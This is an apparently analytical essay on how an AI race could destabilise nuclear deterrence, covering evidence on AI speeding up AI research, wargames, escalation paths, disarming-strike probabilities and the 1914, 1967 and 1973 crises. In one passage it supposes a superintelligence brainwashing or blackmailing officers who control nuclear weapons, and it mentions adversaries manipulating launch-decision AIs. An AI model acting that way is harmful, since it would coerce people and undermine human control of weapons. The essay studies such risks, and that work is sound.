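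One explanation for Anthropic's recent speed-up is that AI now helps to build AI. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) suggests another in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread still active in late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic may have received the same single boost from reasoning training at different times. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, but neither company has had a second such jump.

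The two explanations have different consequences for stability. A single boost makes decisive AI arrive sooner but doesn't shorten the final rise. If AI research has started to speed itself up, the final rise could also be much shorter.

### Does AI research feed on itself?

AI systems already write much of the code for AI research. A self-sustaining acceleration would probably also require them to choose good experiments, a skill researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts on eight research tasks. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On each task, the model or expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single AI chip.

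The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results has improved more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months since 2023 with no sign of acceleration. The newest models therefore seem to be getting much quicker at reaching good answers, while the quality of those answers improves at the same pace as before. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the human ones.

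Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into an existing forecasting model. The model's median date for superintelligence moved from the middle of 2030 to late 2028, and the chance that improving taste alone would produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. Their tasks had quick and reliable scores, which frontier research often lacks. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two AI models they tested fell by about half, although the sample was too small to be sure of the effect.

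*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) found weaker evidence of good judgment. Six models proposed 415 experiments based on seven recent papers and ranked them before anyone had run them. Their first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks did, but the models were not clearly better than simply choosing the experiment they had written down first. Good judgment may, for now, depend heavily on fast feedback.

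In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he has become much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that this will lead to an intelligence explosion, a self-reinforcing rise to superintelligence. More research labour has already produced a speed-up of about two times without a shortage of computing power for experiments. Davidson takes this as evidence against the strictest theories of a compute bottleneck, but thinks one could still appear later.

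Such a bottleneck would help a rival that relied on sabotage, because waiting for new data centres would prolong the final rise.

Some economic models of the loop in which AI helps to make better AI predict that ability would grow towards infinity by a definite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) proves that this cannot happen unless the time each cycle takes, which he calls the *generation time*, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If each cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number can fit into a year, however much each one contributes.

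Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each round of AI improvement can take. Better chip-making machines take decades to develop, and better pretraining takes months. AI can improve the software around a model in seconds, but those gains would probably run out if nothing else changed. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as machines replaced human researchers, settle at a very fast but steady rate of growth, and eventually level off.

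A minimum time per AI generation rules out infinite growth, but that is only mildly reassuring for AI deterrence. Suppose a project is six generations away from decisive AI. If each generation takes three months, the project will get there in 18 months, but if each takes a minimum of two weeks, it could get there in about three months. A government that needs five months to respond would then be too late.

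A rival could not easily work out its deadline from the growth trend. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third might look like the start of a runaway process with a fixed end date. Ord points out that the same pattern fits growth that keeps accelerating without ever becoming infinite. The generation time, or how long a lab takes to replace its internal models, would be a better warning sign if spies could learn it.

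### How people decide when time is short

Simulations offer some evidence about how people behave under this kind of uncertainty. In the game Intelligence Rising, participants explore possible AI futures. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. They reported that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Facilitators' observations can't show how much of the instability came from speed rather than rivalry.

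RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercises address timing more directly. Predd and colleagues describe six runs in which participants discussed a crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor and recommended a response to the US president. Participants first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a performance threshold it considered AGI, and asked for government support.

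Participants had to judge whether the Chinese schedule was realistic, whether the company had really built AGI, and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. They wanted the government to be able to answer the last question quickly.

Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Bypassing the government's usual procedures, as some of them wanted, would shorten the decision step in the timing constraint but leave fewer chances to discover a mistake.

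Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to obstruct Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China. This fits the models in which leaders race less when they fear a catastrophe, although people who already preferred cooperation may have found the safety argument more convincing.

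The scenario fixed China's programme in advance, so the exercises show what Americans might recommend, not how two governments would react to each other. Every run also used the same 12-month schedule. RAND could learn more about time pressure by giving some groups 18 months and others three months, while giving them all the same evidence about the rival's project.

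## How an approaching AI advantage could lead to nuclear war

The United States and China can destroy each other's cities with nuclear weapons, and a state does not lose that ability just by falling behind in AI. But its leaders might believe they were about to lose it. A conventional attack on data centres could also escalate to nuclear war, or a frightened government could put its nuclear forces on such high alert that it launched them by mistake.

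### A deterrent with a deadline

Suppose Chinese leaders conclude that within a year American AI will be able to track their missile submarines and truck-mounted missiles. They could try to catch up in AI, hide their weapons better, or build more of them. If these options looked too slow, they could demand that Washington stop its project and put their nuclear forces on alert to show they were serious. If Washington refused, they would have to back down, attack the project, or use a nuclear weapon while they still could.

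In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares wars between non-nuclear states to wrestling matches, which depend on size and strength, and crises between nuclear states to auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. By this logic, a state that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to force a crisis while the deterrent still worked.

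An all-out surprise attack would make much less sense. American submarines would survive it and retaliate, so striking first would be nearly as bad as being struck. If striking first has a value of −90, being struck −100, and peace 0, then by the threshold formula given earlier, attacking is the better choice only if the chance of an enemy attack is above 90%. If leaders expect peace to end in foreign domination and so value peace at −80, the threshold falls to 50%.

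Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to keep its rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's leading AIs are clearly improving themselves rapidly. But they find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

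In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy demanded their removal and blockaded the island, while his military prepared for air strikes and an invasion. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

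The missiles would not have given Moscow a decisive advantage. The United States had far more warheads, and Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the missiles hardly changed the strategic balance. Kennedy therefore accepted a large risk to counter a much smaller threat than the one Rendall and colleagues consider. But he had photographs of the missiles, and later photographs could confirm their removal. A government worried about a rival's AI would have weaker evidence, which would make a confrontation harder to justify and harder to settle.

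### From data centres to nuclear weapons

Nuclear war could also result from an attack on an AI project, even if neither side wanted it. Suppose the United States fires conventional missiles at several Chinese data centres to stop China's sprint for an AI advantage. China responds by hitting American data centres and the bases that launched the missiles. To prevent another volley, American forces attack Chinese missile launchers, radars and communications. Some of these also serve China's nuclear forces, and one of China's main missiles, the DF-26, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Chinese leaders can't tell whether the Americans are protecting their bases or preparing to disarm China, so they use a few nuclear weapons to force the Americans to stop.

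Cyberattacks could create the same confusion. Fearon points out that disabling a rival's command systems would stop its nuclear forces only temporarily, so an attacker seeking to disarm it permanently would have to follow up with bombs or overthrow its government. A state that lost contact with its missiles during a conflict would therefore have good reason to expect a worse attack within hours.

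The risk of nuclear use depends heavily on how the attack begins. Suppose covert sabotage has a 10% chance of leading to open attacks, open attacks have a 20% chance of spreading to nuclear command systems, and attacks on those systems have a 10% chance of leading to nuclear use. One act of sabotage then carries a 0.2% risk of nuclear use. An open missile attack carries a 2% risk, about the same as ten acts of sabotage.

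Leaders can stop at any of these steps. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days in May 2025 and then agreed to a ceasefire. Stopping would be harder if the two sides were already close to war for another reason. Rendall and colleagues note that Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and they think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to lead to war.

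### High alert and delegated launch

A frightened government might try to protect its deterrent instead of using it. It could move its missiles out of their garrisons, prepare to launch as soon as its sensors indicated an attack, and authorise officers to retaliate if an attack killed the country's leaders. These measures make a disarming strike less likely to succeed, and so less tempting, but they leave fewer people and less time to catch a mistake.

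Both superpowers took such steps during the Cold War. President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that would let a small crew in a bunker order retaliation after an attack had destroyed the leadership. Rendall and colleagues expect automated launch decisions to appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Several governments have pledged to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so.

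They also worry that an adversary could manipulate an AI involved in launch decisions, or that the AI would overlook things people grasp intuitively. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more.

Standing orders can be dangerous even without AI. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane over the island without Moscow's permission. Kennedy's advisers had agreed a few days earlier to bomb the missile site responsible if this happened, and an automated system following that policy would have attacked. Kennedy decided to wait, and the crisis ended the next day.

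A high alert during a crisis could make an accidental launch much more likely. As a rough illustration, suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm a month, and in normal times leaders would launch in response to one in 100,000 of them. The risk of an accidental launch is then about 0.01% a year. Now suppose that in a three-month crisis there is a false alarm every week, and leaders would launch in response to one in 1,000. The risk over those three months is then about 1.3%, roughly a hundred times the risk in a normal year.

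AI can also produce the false alarm. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in September that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran, because an intelligence report said it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* explains that an analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo, and the chatbot had made up the finding. The analyst did not notice, used AI again to format the report, and sent it up the chain of command. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials took a closer look and called off the operation.

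The story comes from four anonymous sources. One of them said the report "almost started a war", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. The article adds that CNN could not find out what the cargo really was. Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026) reports that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Three Democratic senators asked for an investigation by inspectors general, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

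Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (The Intercept) that the episode could have led to human extinction. This goes well beyond the evidence. Boarding the ship would probably have caused a serious diplomatic dispute, but several more steps would have had to follow before anyone used a nuclear weapon. None of the coverage mentions a change in either country's nuclear alert. The episode also had nothing to do with rivalry over AI projects.

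It is still useful evidence about false alarms, because an invented claim looked like any other intelligence and aircraft were launched because of it. Officials had time to check the claim before anyone boarded the ship, but a president told that missiles were minutes away would not have that time. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and that the military had no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it chooses targets.

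### What a disarming strike would require

Some of these dangers arise only if AI can neutralise a nuclear deterrent, or if leaders at least think it can. Fearon argues that a state could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying its rival's weapons in a first strike or by having a defence that stopped nearly all of them, and that AI is unlikely to make either possible.

To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy several submarines at about the same time, along with missiles on trucks, bombers that might be hidden or in the air, and any weapons buried in secret stores. Suppose the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each target. The chance of destroying all of them is:

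| Chance of destroying each target | 10 targets | 100 targets | 300 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

A single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. Failures in a real attack would not be independent, since one flaw in the targeting software could ruin all of it.

Fearon's main objection is that nobody could know the figures in the first column. The attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could realistically rehearse it against the enemy's actual forces. AI might produce better simulations, but they would rest on untested assumptions, and it would be very hard to tell whether their predictions were accurate or badly misleading.

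Fearon draws on *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book by the RAND researcher Edward Geist. Geist's argument concerns *sensor fusion*, which combines reports from satellites, radars, microphones and other sensors into one picture of where the targets are. The difficulty is deciding which reports refer to the same object. If three sensors each report 20 vehicles, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match up the three lists. According to Fearon, Geist concludes from theoretical computer science that some of the problems in a disarming strike are too complex for any computer, however intelligent its software.

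This conclusion may be too strong. Results about a problem's difficulty often concern the worst cases and rely on unproved conjectures, and an attacker might manage with a good approximation. Geist's point about deception is harder to refute. If a state hides 100 missile trucks among 900 convincing decoys, and the attacker's sensors register all 1,000 identically, no AI, however intelligent, can pick out the real ones from that data. The attacker has to hit all 1,000 or find a sensor that can distinguish the trucks from the decoys.

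A state that attacked its enemy's command systems would not need to find every weapon. Fearon thinks a worried state could make such an attack very difficult by separating its nuclear networks more rigorously from all others, and by combining strong encryption with random codes printed on paper. He also passes on a suggestion that, if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

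### What a near-perfect defence would require

The table also applies to missile defence. If a defence has a 99% chance of stopping each of 300 incoming warheads, three will get through on average, and the chance of stopping all of them is only 5%.

Fearon considers a near-perfect defence even less achievable than a disarming strike. The enemy could use hypersonic missiles, which can change course unpredictably, or weapons that go partly into orbit before coming down. It could also choose their routes at random, which an AI couldn't predict without information about the choice. Decoys are cheap and would give the defence many more objects to track. If the enemy feared that AI could take over its missiles in flight, it could program them before launch and block all later contact, but then it couldn't call them back.

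A state can deliver a nuclear bomb without missiles. Fearon suggests that a highly effective missile shield would encourage rivals to smuggle small bombs into the defender's cities, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes, or to release underwater drones near its ports. Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia before its raid on Russian airfields in June 2025. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

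### The case that superintelligence would overcome these limits

People who favour a race to AGI expect that many AI systems working together would speed up technological progress enough to give the state controlling them overwhelming military superiority. *Against racing to AGI* quotes the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". Rendall and colleagues cite writers including Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks and colleagues for the worry that AI could locate submarines and mobile missiles or build a leak-proof defence.

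People may be poor judges of what something far more intelligent could not do. Rendall and colleagues compare them to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. A gorilla could correctly observe that people are weak and slow, but it would not think of rifles. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define an intelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of, as viruses once were, without being improbable.

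Fearon's countermeasures also take time. Moving submarines to a lake or building hundreds of decoys could take years, while a superintelligence might find a new weakness in a command network in days. He replies that new weapons need factories, training and thousands of small decisions, however brilliant the idea. That limits an attacker who needs new hardware more than one who can work through software or people. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control a country's nuclear weapons, and says only that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

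A first strike and a missile defence could also work together, so neither would have to be close to perfect. Suppose a strike destroys 95% of a rival's 300 warheads, leaving 15, and the defence has a 95% chance of stopping each of those. The chance that none gets through is then about 46%, even though neither the strike nor the defence would come close to protecting the attacker alone. The attacker would still have about a 54% chance of losing at least one city, which few leaders would accept unless they expected something much worse.

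Fearon's broader reply is that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, there is no sensible way to choose a policy. The only rational course would then be to destroy all AI research immediately, and a race would be pointless because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. This is a good reason not to base a strategy on the assumption that AI is limited only by physics, but it does not prove that the limits he describes would hold.

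His argument is more convincing if AI is somewhat better than human experts and rivals have several years to adapt. The case for a disarming strike is stronger if a far superhuman AI arrives within months. Even then, a leader would have to stake the country's survival on a plan that no person could fully check, and rely on the AI's own estimate of the plan's chances.

### Fear needs less proof than an attack

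A leader planning a first strike would want to be almost certain that it would work, but even a 5% chance of success is enough to worry a target government whose survival depends on its deterrent. This is one reason beliefs about AI could matter more than its real abilities, as Mueller argues.

Governments could easily hold different beliefs about the same AI because tests of AI ability are imprecise and often misleading. Rendall and colleagues add that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces, so both sides might expect to win.

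Doubt can also encourage caution. Fearon notes that a government that can't rule out hidden intruders in its own systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation, including a first strike. He thinks this worry could be a mild force for peace if both sides share it. Leaders might also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a war over it.

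Fearon does not expect many leaders to plan a nuclear attack just because AI has made one more likely to succeed. The plan would still be too complex to trust, and few political goals would be worth the risk. He worries more about an intense crisis, or the first days of a war, when each side fears that the other is about to strike.

The threshold formula helps explain the difference. Suppose AI lets a state destroy more of its rival's weapons, so that striking first is worth −50 instead of −90, while being struck is still worth −100 and peace is worth 0. Its threshold drops from 90% to 50%. In normal times this changes nothing, because no sensible leader puts the chance of a nuclear attack near 50%. A leader might put it that high after a week of fighting over Taiwan, with command networks failing for unknown reasons. The rival may also realise that the threshold has dropped, which gives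 it a reason to expect an attack.

Fearon proposes making nuclear forces better able to survive, which he thinks is possible. He accepts that some ways of doing this would create new dangers. For example, if American inspectors found a Chinese nuclear bomb hidden in a port during a crisis, Washington would have trouble believing it was there only for retaliation.

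## Mobilization and first strikes in 1914, 1967 and 1973

Governments have occasionally faced the kind of crisis that worries Fearon most, in which each side fears that the other will strike within days. In July 1914 the European powers hurried to call up their armies before their enemies did. Israel struck first in June 1967, although it was unsure whether Egypt would attack, but held back in October 1973, when it was almost certain that Egypt and Syria would. If nothing else had changed, Schelling's threshold would imply that Israel had more reason to strike in 1973 than in 1967, because an attack looked more likely. Other conditions must have outweighed the fear of attack.

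### The mobilizations of 1914

The armies of continental Europe relied on reservists, who lived at home in peacetime. Before fighting a major war, a government had to *mobilize*, which meant calling up these men, equipping them and sending them to the frontier by train. An army could multiply its strength this way in about two weeks.

The crisis began on 28 June, when a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, and Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary. Russia sided with Serbia, and France was Russia's ally. In 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, the crisis lasts five weeks, but the governments took most of the decisive steps in the last eight days:

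| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Russia orders partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary only |
| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilization at about 6 p.m. |
| 31 July | Austria-Hungary orders general mobilization; Germany declares a "state of danger of war" and gives Russia until noon the next day to stand down |
| 1 August | France orders mobilization at 3.40 p.m. and Germany at 5 p.m.; Germany declares war on Russia at 7.10 p.m. |
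| 2 August | Germany demands passage through Belgium |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France |
| 4 August | German troops enter Belgium; Britain declares war on Germany |

According to the chronology *On This Day*, German officials had drafted the declaration of war on Russia before noon on 1 August, hours before they ordered mobilization. Rickard's *31 July 1914* (2007) records that Italy, Germany's ally, had decided the day before to stay neutral.

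### Why German mobilization meant war

A country could mobilize and then keep its army waiting at the border, but German generals thought this was too dangerous for them because they expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Under the Schlieffen Plan, most of the German army would attack through Belgium and defeat France before turning east. The planners allowed six weeks for this, roughly the time they expected Russia to need to gather its forces (Sass, 2014, *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*). Once Russia began to mobilize, each day Germany waited left it less time to defeat France.

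Germany's timetable was even tighter because of Liège, a Belgian city that controlled a vital railway junction. The Germans needed to capture its bridges and tunnels intact, before the Belgians could prepare their defences. Van Evera (1984) explains in *The Cult of the Offensive* that special units therefore had orders to attack Belgium and Luxembourg immediately after the mobilization order, long before the rest of the army was ready. The generals kept the Liège plan so secret that even the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not know about it.

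Germany had combined mobilizing and attacking in one plan, so any country whose mobilization forced Germany to mobilize would also bring on a war.

Russia's plans were inflexible too. On 28 July its leaders announced that they would mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone. Their officers then told them that no plan for this existed, and that improvising one would disrupt the railway timetables they would need against Germany. The leaders had to choose between mobilizing fully and retreating completely, and on 30 July they chose full mobilization. Van Evera suspects that the officers had neglected to plan for partial mobilization because they thought it dangerous, and that they exaggerated how hard it would be.

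### The belief in attack

By 1914, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large advantage. Snyder (1984) argues in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* that this should have made Europe extremely stable. Instead, governments adopted offensive plans and all feared invasion. In *The Ideology of the Offensive*, Snyder blames the offensive plans on biases within military organizations, whose planners can favour attack even when they only want to defend their country.

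Some arguments for attacking were very poor. Van Evera recounts how the French general Ferdinand Foch claimed to prove that better guns helped the attacker. Foch reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. With guns that fire ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. He ignored that the defenders could shoot from trenches while the attackers crossed open ground.

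This faith in attack made short delays look dangerous. The French chief of staff, Joseph Joffre, told his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. His German counterpart, Helmuth von Moltke, warned Austria-Hungary on 30 July that "every hour of delay makes the situation worse".

Van Evera estimated that a government could gain at most about two to four days by mobilizing first. The other side usually took 6 to 18 hours to detect signs of a secret mobilization and one or two days to decide on a response. By Joffre's figures, a lead of two to four days was worth 20 to 48 miles of ground, which would matter a great deal if the side that mobilized first could keep advancing, but much less if trenches stopped it.

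Van Evera thinks the incentive to move first depends on how secretly a state can act, how much its action changes the balance of forces, and how much it could conquer or defend as a result. Leaders in 1914 overestimated at least the last of these, and some also overestimated how secretly they could act. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, apparently hoped to keep general mobilization quiet, but the German ambassador then arrived at Sazonov's ministry with one of the red posters calling up reservists.

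Van Evera concludes that the war was preemptive only "in some modest measure". He gives more weight to Germany's preventive motive, since its leaders expected Russia to be much stronger by about 1917. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, emphasizes the mechanics more and describes a compulsion to preempt that led every military leader to press for the next step at once.

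### Did the leaders know what they were risking?

In the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military timetables dragged unwilling politicians into war. Russian leaders tried to hide their early preparations, which suggests that they knew how Germany might respond. The French government urged them to say they were slowing these preparations while continuing them. In *The Illusion of Limited War*, Jarausch (1969) similarly describes Bethmann Hollweg as taking a "calculated risk" of a continental war in the hope of splitting Germany's enemies.

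Trachtenberg also thinks that military preparations helped to start serious diplomacy. The Germans had thought Russia was bluffing. After learning of its partial mobilization, Bethmann Hollweg demanded at 3 a.m. on 30 July that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution. Britain also began to offer terms that might have satisfied Austria-Hungary. But Russia then moved to general mobilization, which cut the talks short by leaving leaders too little time to negotiate.

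In Van Evera's view, however, Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilization, before it knew about the general one. If he is right, Russia's lack of a plan for partial mobilization mattered less than the timetable explanation suggests.

Two other contributors to the forum, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, put most of the blame on Germany. Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to a settlement, so the exact order of the mobilizations is a distraction. Schuker believes preventive thinking in France and Russia was mostly confined to soldiers with little political power. Trachtenberg replies that people with more power thought this way too. On 6 August the French president, Raymond Poincaré, feared that Germany might accept American mediation, because he expected to win the war and thought an early peace would leave Germany as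 strong as ever.

Rival powers all favored the same moment for a war in 1914, which is odd because a shift in power that hurts one side usually helps the other. In *Better Now Than Later*, Snyder (2014) treats this as evidence of the limits of rationalist explanations like Fearon's. Part of the explanation may be that France considered whether Russia would fight, as well as the size of armies. Russia was sure to join a war over Serbia but might not join one over a French quarrel with Germany. Some leaders also said things they did not believe. Russia's war minister took a hard line in meetings while privately letting the foreign minister, Sazonov, know how weak the army was.

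The evidence about Moltke weakens the idea that German generals expected an easy victory. In 1905 he predicted that a war with France would be long and exhausting, and some staff studies later concluded that surrounding the French army was impossible. The Strategy Bridge's *A Re-Examination of the Schlieffen Plan* rejects Snyder's view that the plan was a self-fulfilling prophecy, partly because Schlieffen had written several variants and Moltke misread one as suitable for a two-front war.

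Trachtenberg makes it hard to believe that the leaders were helpless, but he does not show that offensive doctrine was unimportant. Leaders can knowingly accept a risk and still misjudge how dangerous it is to wait. If Bethmann Hollweg and Sazonov had thought their armies could hold a defensive line, they could have given the diplomats another week.

### Israel strikes first in 1967

In May 1967 the Soviet Union falsely told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, sent his army into the Sinai Peninsula, which borders Israel, and asked the United Nations to withdraw the peacekeepers there. On the night of 22 May he announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran, Israel's southern sea route, to Israeli ships. Israel had said for ten years that it would treat this as an act of war.

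Israel called up its reserves, who made up most of its army. At full strength the army had more than 200,000 people, from a population of about 2.7 million. Factories and farms lost workers and many of their trucks to the army. Egypt had a much larger population and a standing army, so it could keep its soldiers in Sinai for months. Nasser could therefore put great pressure on Israel without attacking it.

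A mobilized state should keep waiting only if the expected benefit of more diplomacy exceeds the cost of another week on alert. Suppose, for illustration, that a settlement is worth 20 and has a 10% chance of being reached each week. The expected benefit of waiting another week is then 2. If staying mobilized costs 1 a week, the state should wait, but if it costs 3, it should either send its soldiers home or fight. In 1967, sending the soldiers home looked very dangerous to Israel because the Egyptian army was across the border.

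President Lyndon Johnson urged Israel to wait while he tried to organize an international fleet to reopen the straits. On 28 May the Israeli cabinet split evenly over going to war. Jordan's king signed a defence pact with Nasser two days later, and few countries wanted to join Johnson's fleet. By early June the head of Israeli intelligence had visited Washington and come away believing the Americans would no longer object strongly to an attack. The cabinet voted for war on 4 June.

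The next morning, 5 June, nearly the whole Israeli air force flew low over the sea and desert to Egypt's airfields, where most of the planes stood in the open. In about three hours the Israelis destroyed roughly 300 Egyptian aircraft and made many runways unusable. They attacked the air forces of Jordan and Syria later that day. Israel lost 19 aircraft on the first day and won the war in six days.

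Historians disagree about whether the 1967 war was preemptive. Egyptian commanders had prepared an attack for late May, but Nasser called it off after American and Soviet warnings. American intelligence judged that the Egyptian army was deployed for defence, and expected Israel to win whichever side attacked first. Yitzhak Rabin, who commanded the Israeli army, said in 1968 that he did not think Nasser had wanted war. Menachem Begin, a minister in 1967 and later prime minister, said in 1982 that the Egyptian deployment did not prove that Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him.

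Israel's leaders had less information at the time, and the danger was growing. Nasser could have changed his mind again, and Iraqi troops were on their way to Jordan. Israel attacked partly to preempt an attack, but also to reopen the straits, show that its threats were serious, and end a mobilization it could not sustain.

The threshold formula shows how these motives can lead to an attack even when the enemy will probably not strike. In an earlier example, peace was worth 0, striking first −40 and being struck −100, so a leader should strike if the chance of an enemy attack was above 40%. If a closed strait and an open-ended mobilization reduce the value of peace to −30, the threshold drops to 10/70, or about 14%.

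### Golda Meir waits in 1973

Before dawn on 6 October 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, learned from an Egyptian source that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. Her chief of staff, David Elazar, asked for an air strike on Syria and a full mobilization. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, opposed the strike and wanted to call up fewer soldiers. Meir approved the mobilization of at least 100,000 people but refused the strike because she expected that nobody would help Israel if it attacked first.

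Meir was thinking mainly of the United States, which supplied most of Israel's advanced weapons. The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, had warned Israel not to preempt, and Meir told the American ambassador that morning that Israel would not strike first. The Egyptians and Syrians attacked at about 2 p.m., four hours earlier than the Israelis expected.

The early fighting went badly for Israel. Fewer than 500 Israeli soldiers held the forts along the Suez Canal, and Egypt sent tens of thousands of men across within a day. On the Golan Heights, fewer than 200 Israeli tanks faced about 1,400 Syrian ones. Israel eventually pushed both armies back, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died in the war, compared with fewer than 1,000 in 1967.

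Israel's refusal to strike first caused only some of these losses. Mobilization took two or three days, so calling up the reserves on 4 October would probably have helped more than a first strike. But Israel's intelligence chiefs had considered war unlikely, and an expensive alert that spring had ended without an attack, which made another alert harder to justify.

A strike would also have achieved much less than in 1967. Egypt and Syria had built concrete shelters for their aircraft and installed Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, and low cloud hung over the Syrian front. When Israel did attack Syria's missile batteries the next day, it lost six aircraft and destroyed only one battery, although better preparation might have improved the result.

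Because Israel had waited, Meir could show that Egypt and Syria had started the war. American cargo planes began delivering weapons on 14 October and brought more than 22,000 tons within a month. Washington also provided $2.2 billion in emergency aid. Kissinger later suggested that Israel would have received nothing if it had struck first. He may have exaggerated, since the Americans also wanted to match a Soviet airlift to Egypt and Syria and might have helped Israel anyway.

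If the loss of American help made striking first worth −110, compared with −100 for being struck, the threshold would be 110%, so even a certain attack would not justify a strike. Israel could also wait more safely in 1973 because the Sinai and the Golan Heights, captured in 1967, kept the fighting away from its cities.

### Reiter's count

Preemptive wars are rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter classified three of 67 interstate wars since 1816 as preemptive: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950, and the war of June 1967.

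Whether any of the three was preemptive is open to dispute. Copeland would call the First World War preventive, and later statements by Rabin and Begin cast doubt on whether Israel's 1967 attack was preemptive. China entered a Korean War already under way, and it also wanted to keep North Korea as a buffer against American forces. A stricter count could therefore include no purely preemptive wars.

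*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher figure because it counts pre-emptive and preventive wars together. Its best estimate is 29% of 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars, or about 23 wars, with a range of 19% to 33% depending on classification. The share was 15–18% before 1900 and 30–39% after 1945. These numbers are compatible with Reiter's if most of the 23 wars were preventive.

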